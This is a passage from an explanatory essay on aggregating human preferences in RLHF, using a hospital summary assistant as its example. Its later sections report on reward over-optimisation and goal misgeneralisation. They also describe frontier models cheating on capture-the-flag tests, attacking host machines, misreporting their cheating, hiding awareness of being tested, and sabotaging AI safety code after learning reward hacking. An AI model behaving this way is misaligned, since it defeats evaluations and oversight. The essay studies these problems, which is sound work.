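| 80% of patients always want one style and 20% always want the other | 68% | 100% | Every pair 80–20 |

More training for raters might help with carelessness. It wouldn't help with pairs that are too close to call, though a wrong label does little harm there. If the patients disagree because they have different values, training them to agree would destroy the information the hospital was trying to collect.

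The hospital can tell the three situations apart by showing some pairs to many patients and some patients the same pair twice. Real data will mix all three, and patients who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

The way raters read may also help distinguish hard cases from careless rating. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while switching between the two responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. A rater who keeps switching is probably facing a hard case, while one who skims both responses once may just be careless.

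### When majorities go round in a circle

In the earlier example, most people preferred A to B, B to C and A to C. Now suppose that 80% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, but 60% prefer C to A. Whichever summary the hospital picks, a majority would prefer one of the others.

The patients don't have to be confused for this to happen. These groups would produce exactly those percentages:

| Share of patients | Preferences |
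|---|---|
| 40% | A, then B, then C |
| 20% | B, then C, then A |
| 30% | C, then A, then B |
| 10% | A over B, B over C, and C over A |

Only the last group breaks the transitivity axiom. Without that group, the majorities would still form a cycle, with about 78% for A over B, 67% for B over C and 56% for C over A. But disagreement between consistent people can't explain the whole pattern. Anyone with a consistent ranking supports at most two of the three majority choices, so if everyone were consistent, the three percentages would add up to at most 200%. Across all patients they add up to 210%, so at least 10% of patients must have contradicted themselves.

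If the hospital collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.41 and both B and C a score of 0.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Best-fitting prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 80% | 60% |
| B with C | 70% | 50% |
| A with C | 40% | 60% |

The model predicts that 60% of patients prefer A to C, but 60% actually prefer C. An assistant trained on these scores will move towards A, and the scores alone don't show that most patients would rather have C. More comparisons won't help, because the percentages are already exact.

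### Hidden differences and the Borda count

The fit ranks A first because A has the highest average win rate. A wins 80% of its comparisons with B and 40% of those with C, an average of 60%, while B and C each average 45%. Ranking options by their average win rate against all the others is a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry fitting always ranks options this way if there is unlimited data, every pair comes up equally often and the model can give each option any score.

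Their theorem covers any *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, which instructions they followed or what mood they were in. A company that pools everyone's comparisons is therefore implicitly combining their preferences by a voting rule, the Borda count.

One well-known weakness of the Borda count is that the result depends on which other options are on the list. If the hospital adds two near copies of C to the circular example, A's average falls to 50% and B's rises to 57.5%, so B takes first place even though no one has changed their mind. An assistant that usually writes in one style will produce many near copies. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work showing that suitably reweighting the comparisons can make the fit robust to copies.

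Another weakness is that raters can gain by lying. Suppose 60 of 100 patients rank the summaries A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, A, C. A wins with an average of 80%, against 70% for B. If the 40 falsely rank A last, A's average falls to 60% and B wins. A hospital's patients may have no reason to lie, but an organised group rating answers about politics might.

### When a mild majority outvotes a strong minority

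Suppose 60% of patients gain 1 from summary A and nothing from B, while 40% gain 5 from B and nothing from A. Perhaps A is slightly quicker to read, and B explains a term the second group doesn't know. If everyone picks the summary that is better for them, A wins 60–40 and gets a score lead of 0.41. But the average gain is $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ from A and $0.4 \times 5 = 2.0$ from B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This is slightly more convenient for most customers but seriously hurts students who depend on the money.

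Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fitting method can always identify the option with the highest average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. The fit ranks options by average utility when personal differences are distributed the same way for every option. It tends to fail when one summary matters far more to some patients than the other summaries do, which is when the hospital would most want the ranking to be right.

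They add that giving less weight to extreme preferences isn't always bad. A rule that added up how strongly people felt would give great influence to anyone who held extreme views or pretended to.

### How much welfare can get lost

Real people don't always pick what is best for them, and surprisingly, this helps. Suppose each patient chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score gap equal to their gain. Patients who gain only 1 from A then choose it 73% of the time, while those who gain 5 from B choose B 99% of the time. B now wins 56–44 overall, because people choose more consistently when they have more at stake.

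This effect is limited, however. If B were worth 50 to the minority instead of 5, the share of them voting for it could rise only from 99% to 100%. So if only 20% of patients gained 50 from B, A would still win by 58% to 42%, even though the average gain would be 0.8 from A and 10 from B.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They define a method's *distortion* as the best average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method does achieve, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number $\beta$ measures how reliably people's choices follow them. If each rater gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

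$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$

This is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$, where someone with the largest possible stake chooses correctly 73% of the time, and about 2.5 for $\beta = 5$, where they choose correctly 99% of the time.

The proof uses a population that splits 50–50 on every pair of summaries. With $\beta = 5$, suppose about 9% of patients get a utility of 1 from one special summary and 0 from all the others, while the remaining 91% get 0 from the special summary and 0.04 from each of the others. The minority almost always chooses the special summary, which exactly balances the majority's slight preference for the others. The special summary's average utility is 2.5 times that of any other, but no method could identify it from these votes. If each patient judged several pairs and the hospital recorded who gave which answer, it could look for the 9% who consistently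 choose the same summary.

Standard RLHF fits what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user", whose utilities best explain everybody's choices at once. For large $\beta$, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about $\beta$, twice the unavoidable minimum. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. In the example behind this result, most comparisons involve a summary that the original assistant almost never writes. RLHF fits those comparisons well at the expense of the others, so the assistant then has to choose between two summaries with wrong scores. Gölz and colleagues haven't settled how large the distortion can get when the comparisons come from the original assistant's own output, so the hospital would be wise to collect them that way.

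All these figures describe worst cases. A hospital whose patients mostly want the same thing will lose far less.

### When the fit overrules everyone

Losing track of intensity is perhaps forgivable, since nobody asked the raters about it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested standard fitting against two more modest demands from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions:

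- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers A to B, A gets the higher score.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking that the model can express agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted scores produce that ranking.

The example of the lying patients violates the majority condition. After the 40 patients change their answers, 60% still prefer A to each of the other summaries, but B has the highest Borda count.

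The Borda count does satisfy Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues showed that standard fitting can violate even this when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is in the last layer of a typical reward model. Suppose 60% of patients like detail, 40% dislike it, and everyone slightly prefers a polite summary. When two summaries differ only by one unit of detail, 60% choose the more detailed one, so the model gives each unit a value of about 0.4. In other pairs, one summary has two more units of detail and is also more polite. Detail still decides everybody's choice, so 60% choose that summary again. Its extra detail should give it a lead of about 0.8, but the 60% share implies a lead of only 0.4, so the model gives politeness a value of about −0.4. It then scores a rude summary above a polite one with the same content, although every patient prefers the polite one.

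Asking patients directly about politeness would help here, but it wouldn't work in every case. Ge and colleagues prove that the violation can occur even when the data includes the unanimous comparison and covers all pairs equally. Their theorem assumes fixed features, so it doesn't directly apply to a network that learns new features during training.

### Keeping track of disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should predict a range of scores for each text instead of a single number. In one version of this *distributional preference learning*, the network gives each text $a$ a mean $\mu_a$ and a spread $\sigma_a$, and predicts that people prefer A to B with probability

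$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. A text that some raters love and others hate gets a large spread. This is different from the doubt caused by having too little data, because it remains however many comparisons the hospital collects.

The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's data, in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They mixed the two sets together and didn't tell the model which criterion applied to each pair. The texts themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness alone and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness alone. With the mixture, the figure fell to 53%, which correctly indicated that the model was missing information.

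The spread can also make training more cautious. One experiment tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model that rated each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores did so 13% of the time. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only slightly, from 68% to 66%.

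Such caution effectively gives a veto to whoever dislikes a text most. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, but in the hospital it would remove "There is a small chance that it is cancer" because some patients hate reading it, even if others badly want to know. The method also can't recover how strongly raters felt, since it works from the same comparisons, which don't record it.

### Different rewards for different people

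If the hospital knows which group each patient belongs to, it can give A to the 60% who like it and B to the 40% who need it. The average gain is then $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 5 = 2.6$, more than the hospital could achieve with any single summary.

Training a separate reward model for each group is harder when the groups overlap. A patient may be over 70, a non-native speaker and a former nurse, and ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, many with hardly any patients. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that learns one policy for all the combinations from a single comparison per person. It extends the best possible distortion guarantee from the whole population to every group at once. The number of comparisons it needs grows only slowly with the number of groups, but a very small group still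 requires a lot of data.

They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. In the worst-served group, the distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that treated everyone alike. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, the group's distortion can approach 1, meaning almost nothing is lost. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, dividing them into groups doesn't improve the worst case.

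A reward model can also adapt to one person. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used information from the user's chat history and predicted clear preferences correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. But participants in the same study didn't always prefer personalised answers. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer that used their personal information 39% of the time and the one that didn't 42% of the time. When the chatbot used the information as much as possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

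Personalisation means giving up a common standard. The hospital has to collect and store facts about its patients, and it may guess wrongly what an elderly patient wants. Patients with the same finding could also receive different accounts of it. The hospital could reasonably personalise the tone and the amount of explanation, but not which findings a summary mentions.

### A policy that no other beats

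*Nash learning from human feedback* gives up on scores and treats training as a game. Two assistants each write a summary of the same report, and the one whose summary people prefer wins. The method looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the circular example, the policy is to write A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. A rival that always writes A beats B 80% of the time and C 40% of the time, and draws with A, so its overall success is

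$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4 = 0.5$

The same is true of rivals that always write B or always write C. The mixture uses C most often, although the Bradley–Terry fit ranked C tied for last.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from single comparisons, even with a limit on how far the policy may move from the original model. This is a strong argument for using it when preferences are mixed. But it doesn't recover how strongly raters prefer one answer over another. If the 60% who slightly prefer A choose it every time, A beats B and Nash learning always produces A, even though the average gain from B is much larger.

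The hospital would also have to accept that chance decides which summary a patient gets. Because the method doesn't produce a score for each summary, nobody can look up why the assistant favours one style.

### Choosing a voting rule openly

If fitting a reward model amounts to holding an election, the hospital could choose the voting rule deliberately. Ge and colleagues propose *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. A summary's Copeland score is the number of other summaries that it beats by majority. Among the summaries that some weighting of the model's features could rank first, the rule picks the one with the highest score, then fills the remaining places in the same way. It never overrules a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both of the demands that standard fitting fails to meet.

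In the circular example, each summary beats exactly one other, so all three tie and the hospital needs a way to choose between them. The rule also ignores the size of each majority, so 51% counts as much as 99%. And it produces only a ranking, so someone still has to choose the numbers used in training.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a more practical algorithm that can handle incomplete rankings and circular majorities. The algorithm still sometimes violates the two demands, but less often than Bradley–Terry fitting does. Running it efficiently with many options and extending it beyond weighted sums of features are still open problems.

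The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into one can always follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options based only on how voters rank those two, and avoid letting one voter decide every outcome. The hospital can at least say which rule it uses and why. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on many questions and have other chances to be in the majority. If the same 40% of patients lose every time, that justification is weak, and the hospital may have reason to give their answers extra weight.

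### Values without a common scale

A patient who can't choose between a clearer summary and a more complete one may find them *incomparable*, rather than being confused or thinking them equally good. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) lets raters report incomparability separately from equality. One way to tell the difference is to improve one option slightly. If the summaries are equally good, correcting a typo in one should make the patient prefer it. If the patient still can't choose, the summaries are incomparable.

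Drago and colleagues' model learns several numbers for each option, such as one for clarity and one for completeness, and predicts a clear preference when one option is better on every count. The hospital has to decide in advance how many numbers to use. Drago and colleagues also prove that no model that treats incomparability properly can keep the mathematical shape of the Bradley–Terry loss that guarantees training won't get stuck on a second-best fit. Their model usually leads to a set of reasonable policies instead of a single best one.

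Lambert and colleagues trace reward models to the old assumption that "any and all preferences and goals can be quantified and measured". They mention economists who doubt this, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a patient may want reassurance but also wish to be someone who can face bad news.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, goes further, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, no utility function can represent human values completely, and better data won't produce the correct weights because there are none. Spizzirri accepts that a system can keep several objectives separate and list the options that no other option beats on every count. But the system still has to act on one of them, which requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary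 choice or a person to decide each case.

That concession is also the best reply to the argument. The hospital has to send the patient some text, and if it sends neither summary, the patient has only the original report. Even if no weighting of clarity and completeness is correct, some are clearly bad, such as one that would drop a cancer diagnosis to save a sentence. Berlin's view is a reason not to treat the score as a measurement of what is truly best, but the hospital can still use a score as a decision that it can defend and later change. Spizzirri mainly objects to fixed goals that nobody revises, and he accepts that these are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, a description that fits the summarising assistant.

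The hospital could also leave some of the weighing to patients by asking each one beforehand whether they want a short answer or the full detail. Those who choose the short answer won't know what it leaves out, so the hospital would still have to decide what every summary must contain.

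## Training on the fitted reward and testing what was learned

The hospital now has a score it is willing to defend, so it can start training the assistant. Two of the five conditions are still untested. The score has to stay valid for the unfamiliar summaries that training produces, and the assistant has to learn to pursue what earns the score, not something that coincided with it during training.

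### When the score rises and quality falls

The assistant can raise its score by writing better summaries or by writing summaries that the reward model overrates. Early in training, most of the gain usually comes from better summaries. If training goes on too long, the true quality of the summaries can fall while the score is still rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

To observe this, someone has to judge outputs from many stages of training, and paying people to do it is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true measure of quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to fit smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimised a chatbot against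 a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

They optimised either by ordinary reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the chatbot unchanged, has it write $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

To put the results on one scale, they measured how far each policy had moved from the starting one. The measure is the KL divergence, the same quantity that the usual training aim penalises. If the new assistant typically writes texts that are 55 times as likely as they were before, the divergence is about 4, the natural logarithm of 55. Gao and colleagues work with its square root, $d$, which in this case is 2. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

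$R = d(a - bd)$

where $a$ is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and $b$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. At $d = 10$ it is back to zero, so the outputs are no better than before anyone optimised them.

| Summaries to choose from | Distance $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
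| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| About $7 \times 10^{43}$ | 10 | 0 |

Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, so reaching the peak in this example would take more summaries than anyone could generate. Real proxies can be much worse than the invented one. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers per prompt, and by then gold scores had started to fall for some proxies. They had chosen the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results beyond that.

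Reinforcement learning can go further, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Its curve was

$R = d(a - b \ln d)$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, true reward peaks at about $d = 2.7$ and is gone by $d = 7.4$.

Part of the gap between the two scores comes from random noise. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as the quality does. Picking the highest scores then selects for errors that raise the score as much as for quality, so only half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of noise shrinks the gain but can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

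The policy with 6 billion parameters didn't exploit the proxy more than the one with 1.2 billion, and both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance from where they started training. These policies couldn't manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating the result to systems that can.

The experiment also leaves out raters' mistakes, because it defines the gold model's scores as correct. If raters overlook missing follow-up scans, a gold model fitted to their choices won't penalize them either, and patients could be worse off well before the gold score peaks.

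Methods such as DPO, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the truth and found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for length didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

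### Deciding how far to train

The usual safeguard is the penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. Suppose one in a million of the starting assistant's summaries repeats "you will be fine" in every sentence, and the reward model overrates such summaries by 10 points relative to all others. The best policy multiplies their odds by $e^{10/\beta}$, so they make up about 2% of summaries when $\beta = 1$ and 99.8% when $\beta = 0.5$. The penalty works well until $\beta$ falls below some point, and then it hardly works at all. The hospital can't calculate that point without knowing how badly the reward model overrates the worst texts.

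Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, though they suspect this depends on the training settings. Stopping early is simple, but the proxy score doesn't fall when true quality does, so the hospital would need radiologists to rate new summaries during training to know when to stop.

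How far it is safe to go also depends on how much data the reward model has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as a selection problem. Each possible response has a true quality drawn from a bell curve, and comparisons can help only with responses that appear in them. The best of $M$ random draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln M}$ standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with $M$. Roughly, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

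$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the divergence from the starting policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln(pM)$, further training has nothing real left to gain and may only exploit errors.

If $pM$ is 10,000, the limit on $K$ is 9.2. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the limit rises to 13.8, but the largest possible gain grows by only 22%.

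Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold reward, far more than a straight line or an ordinary square root. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted samples from the starting model instead of training a policy, and they haven't yet tried the law on human preferences.

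Their proof assumes that someone chose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it doesn't cover comparisons collected during training. Those comparisons may be more useful. Gao and colleagues estimate that covering the same distance in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $b\,d \ln k$ to the true reward. In the example where the true reward had fallen to zero by $d = 7.4$, four rounds would raise it to 5.1 at that distance. This assumes that every round follows the same curve and that the distances add up, which can't remain true as the number of rounds grows without limit. But the estimate fits what Christiano and colleagues saw in Pong, where the policy learned badly if all the comparisons came from the start of training.

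### Building doubt into the score

A reward model that also estimated its own uncertainty might allow longer training. A common approach is to fit several reward models and subtract a penalty from the reward where they disagree. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared this with other methods, including two that guard against errors in a single reward model.

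Suppose three summaries score 2, 1.5 and 0, and the scores could be wrong by 1 point in total. Ordinary training moves the assistant towards always writing the first. A *worst-case* method treats the score of whichever summary the assistant writes most often as 1 point too high, so the assistant learns to write the first two equally often, even though the first scored higher. A *regret* method minimizes the largest amount by which another policy could do better if the scores were wrong. The assistant then learns to write the first summary 75% of the time and the second 25%.

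| Method | Highest gold reward reached |
|---|---|
| Regret | 1.43 |
| Ordinary training (GRPO algorithm) | 1.27 |
| Ordinary training (PPO algorithm) | 1.20 |
| Several reward models, minus their disagreement | 1.00 |
| Several reward models, averaged | 0.94 |
| Worst case | 0.79 |

Most of the cautious methods did worse than no caution at all. The comparison is a little unfair to them because it scores each method at its best point in training. This ignores the benefit of preventing a later collapse in quality, and a hospital without a gold model won't know when that best point is. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to tune their own method. Their chatbot had only 0.5 billion parameters, so the ranking could change with larger models.

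Another approach is to change what the reward model can learn. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the score from many parts that can only add to it, and push most of those parts towards zero. The model also treats the strength of each part as uncertain. They tested it on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for theirs, although nothing in its training identified length as a problem.

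Two experts then compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the chatbot trained on the new reward model in 51% of their judgements and the original chatbot in 31%. This is encouraging, but a chatbot trained on an ordinary reward model might also have beaten the original, and the experts weren't shown answers from one.

### Does reward become the goal?

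Even with a perfect score, the assistant could learn to pursue something else. A neural network's update rule doesn't guarantee that a system trained on reward will aim for reward, though much of the worry about reward tampering depends on assuming that it will.

The rule strengthens whatever in the network led to a high-scoring text. When the assistant writes a good summary of the nodule report, the active parts of the network presumably deal with the nodule, the date of the next scan and plain English, and a high score strengthens those parts. The rule can strengthen a tendency to pursue the score only if the network was also representing the score and choosing words to raise it. On this view, reward shapes the network and becomes its aim only under special circumstances.

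An assistant trained this way might understand exactly how the ratings database works and still not tamper with it. Changing the database would raise its future scores, but training has never made it act for the sake of future scores. If it aims to inform patients, it could even have a reason not to tamper, because it can predict that being rewarded for tampering would turn it into a system that tampers and leaves patients less well informed.

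Training selects for high reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If clear and complete summaries always score highest, an assistant that aims for clarity and completeness does as well as one that aims for the score. Proofs that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that maximises reward assume that the learner tries every action in every situation, which no sensible system would do outside a simulation.

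People's learned goals can override reward. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be highly rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medication that makes the drug less rewarding. He doesn't find this comforting, because a system that edits its own reward function to suit its current goals is hard for a designer to predict.

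Those who expect reward-seeking reply that reward never matches the intended goal perfectly. In the earlier example, patients who hadn't seen the original report gave soothing summaries 4 extra points. An assistant that works out what raters will like earns those points, so training favours it over one that works out what the patient needs wherever the two differ. Human examples are also weak evidence about neural networks, because the brain does much more than learn from reward.

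The argument that there is no reward-seeking tendency to strengthen is less plausible for a language model than for a network with no prior training. Before it receives its first reward, a language model has been trained on text about exams, graders and performance targets, and probably about RLHF itself. If it predicts what the grader will favor while generating a high-scoring answer, the update can strengthen that tendency too.

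So a designer can't assume that the system will aim at reward, or that it won't. Reward-seeking should be more likely when the score has errors that the system can predict and when the system can represent whoever gives the score. Both conditions usually hold for a language model trained on human ratings.

Byrnes warns that training for long enough can fit a system's motivations to the reward so closely that they include the reward's mistakes. But stopping early may leave the system with motivations that fit the reward only loosely, which can lead to unpredictable behavior in new situations. He considers a fixed stopping point too crude and suggests limiting only certain kinds of updates, but he doesn't claim to have a solution.

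### Agents that learned a different goal

It is easy to deliberately produce a mismatch between the reward and what an agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game where the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. This reward was correct, but during training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

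*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system in a new situation keeps its abilities but uses them for a goal other than the one the reward expressed. It can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable system can pursue the wrong goal effectively.

Further experiments produced other wrong goals:

- An agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner.
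- Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had apparently learned the colour and not the shape.
- A third agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest took one key. Keys were scarce in training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

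In the last case, the agent treated a means as an end even though it was trained on the true reward, which it received only for chests.

More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find them anywhere in the level. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept heading for the corner until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area. A designer therefore can't tell beforehand how much variety is enough.

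The hospital could make the same mistake without noticing. Suppose every report in its training data gives the follow-up date in the last line. An assistant that has learned to tell patients when to come back and one that has learned to restate the last line will write the same summaries and get the same scores. Their summaries will differ only when a report from another clinic puts the date at the top. Including reports from other clinics in the training data would help, but someone would first have to realise that the position of the date might matter.

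None of these agents seems to have aimed for reward, which supports the view that reward needn't become the goal. However, small networks that see only the pixels of a game can't represent the person or program that scores them, so the experiments can't show whether language models would come to aim for reward.

It is also hard to say exactly what the agents learned. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, though their further tests favoured "move right". They also found that the part of the system that chose actions had learned to go right, while the part that estimated how well things were going had learned to value a location. A network may therefore not have a single goal.

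### Cheating by language models

Language models now provide much evidence about what systems do when a shortcut would help them succeed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to break into a computer system and find a hidden "flag" without going outside set limits. Every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, with 475 runs per model. Chance could account for the differences between the three GPT models. The news site Forkast reports that in separate tests METR, which evaluates AI models, detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had evaluated before.

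The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models searched for solutions online, attacked the machines that hosted them and probed the evaluation software for answers. AISI thinks training techniques, and not just ability, largely determine how a model cheats.

These figures measure behaviour, which several different goals could produce. A model that breaks out of its limits to find the flag may be aiming for a good score, or it may be trying to finish the task and giving too little weight to the rules. It may also have no particular aim and be repeating a habit that was rewarded in training. In AISI's tests, finding the flag both completes the task and earns the score, so a cheating rate can't distinguish between the first two explanations. A low rate is also ambiguous, because a model that recognises a test may behave better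 there than elsewhere.

There is more direct evidence that models reason about how others will evaluate them. Forkast also describes a test for deliberate underperformance that Apollo, an AI safety organisation, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model tried to work out what the test was measuring and act accordingly, but in about 70% of these samples it was completely wrong, so its strategy didn't work. Current models clearly do think about the grader, but that doesn't make a high score their final aim, just as a person may think hard about an examiner because they want to become a doctor.

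In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues published an Anthropic study that is more informative about goals, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

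They then repeated the training with a prompt that told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. The same tricks earned reward in both cases, but the model learned very different things from them. Apparently, a model learns something about what sort of system it is when it earns reward by doing something it believes is forbidden, but not when it has permission.

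The researchers planted the knowledge and chose tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the 12% is no guide to how often ordinary training goes wrong. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer a system's goal from its reward function, because the reward was only one of the things that determined what the model learned.

### Checking what the assistant has learned

The hospital has to do its own tests. The most useful is probably to have radiologists with access to the original reports compare the latest summaries with earlier ones at regular intervals during training. If the reward model scores the new summaries higher but the radiologists don't prefer them, the hospital should stop training or collect new comparisons.

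Small samples can mislead, though. If radiologists would prefer the new version only 48% of the time, it still has about a one in four chance of winning a majority of 300 comparisons. Rare errors are even easier to miss. If an assistant leaves out a dangerous finding in one summary in a thousand, there is a 74% chance that an audit of 300 summaries will contain no such omission. And if the hospital uses the same 300 ratings to choose the best of twenty versions, it is doing best-of-n sampling and may pick a version that scored well because of the radiologists' errors, so it should confirm its choice with new ratings.

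Ratings of typical summaries can't distinguish goals that lead to the same typical summaries. To distinguish them, the hospital needs unusual cases in which the intended goal and the alternatives would lead to different summaries.

| The assistant may have learned to | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the last line of the report | Move the follow-up date to the top | The summary leaves out the date |
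| Reassure patients | Use a report that clearly describes cancer | The summary blurs the diagnosis |
| Satisfy raters | Mention that the raters won't check for follow-up scans | The summary leaves out the scan |

These tests can rule out a particular rival, as Langosco and colleagues ruled out the wall. They can't establish that the intended goal is the only one left, because someone has to think of each rival before testing for it. The third test also doesn't show why an assistant includes the scan. It may do so for the patient's sake, out of habit, or because it suspects that the message about the raters is a test.

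Asking the assistant afterwards is easy but unreliable. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit to them, and described what they had done as wrong less than half of the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers can reveal more, but Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has learned to hide its awareness of being tested.

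Researchers can also look inside the network for a pattern of activity that appears when the assistant represents its raters, suppress that pattern, and see whether the summaries change. If the summaries get worse only in ways that raters would notice, the assistant was probably writing to get the raters' approval. Such a change is better evidence than the pattern alone, since an assistant could represent the raters without aiming for their approval.

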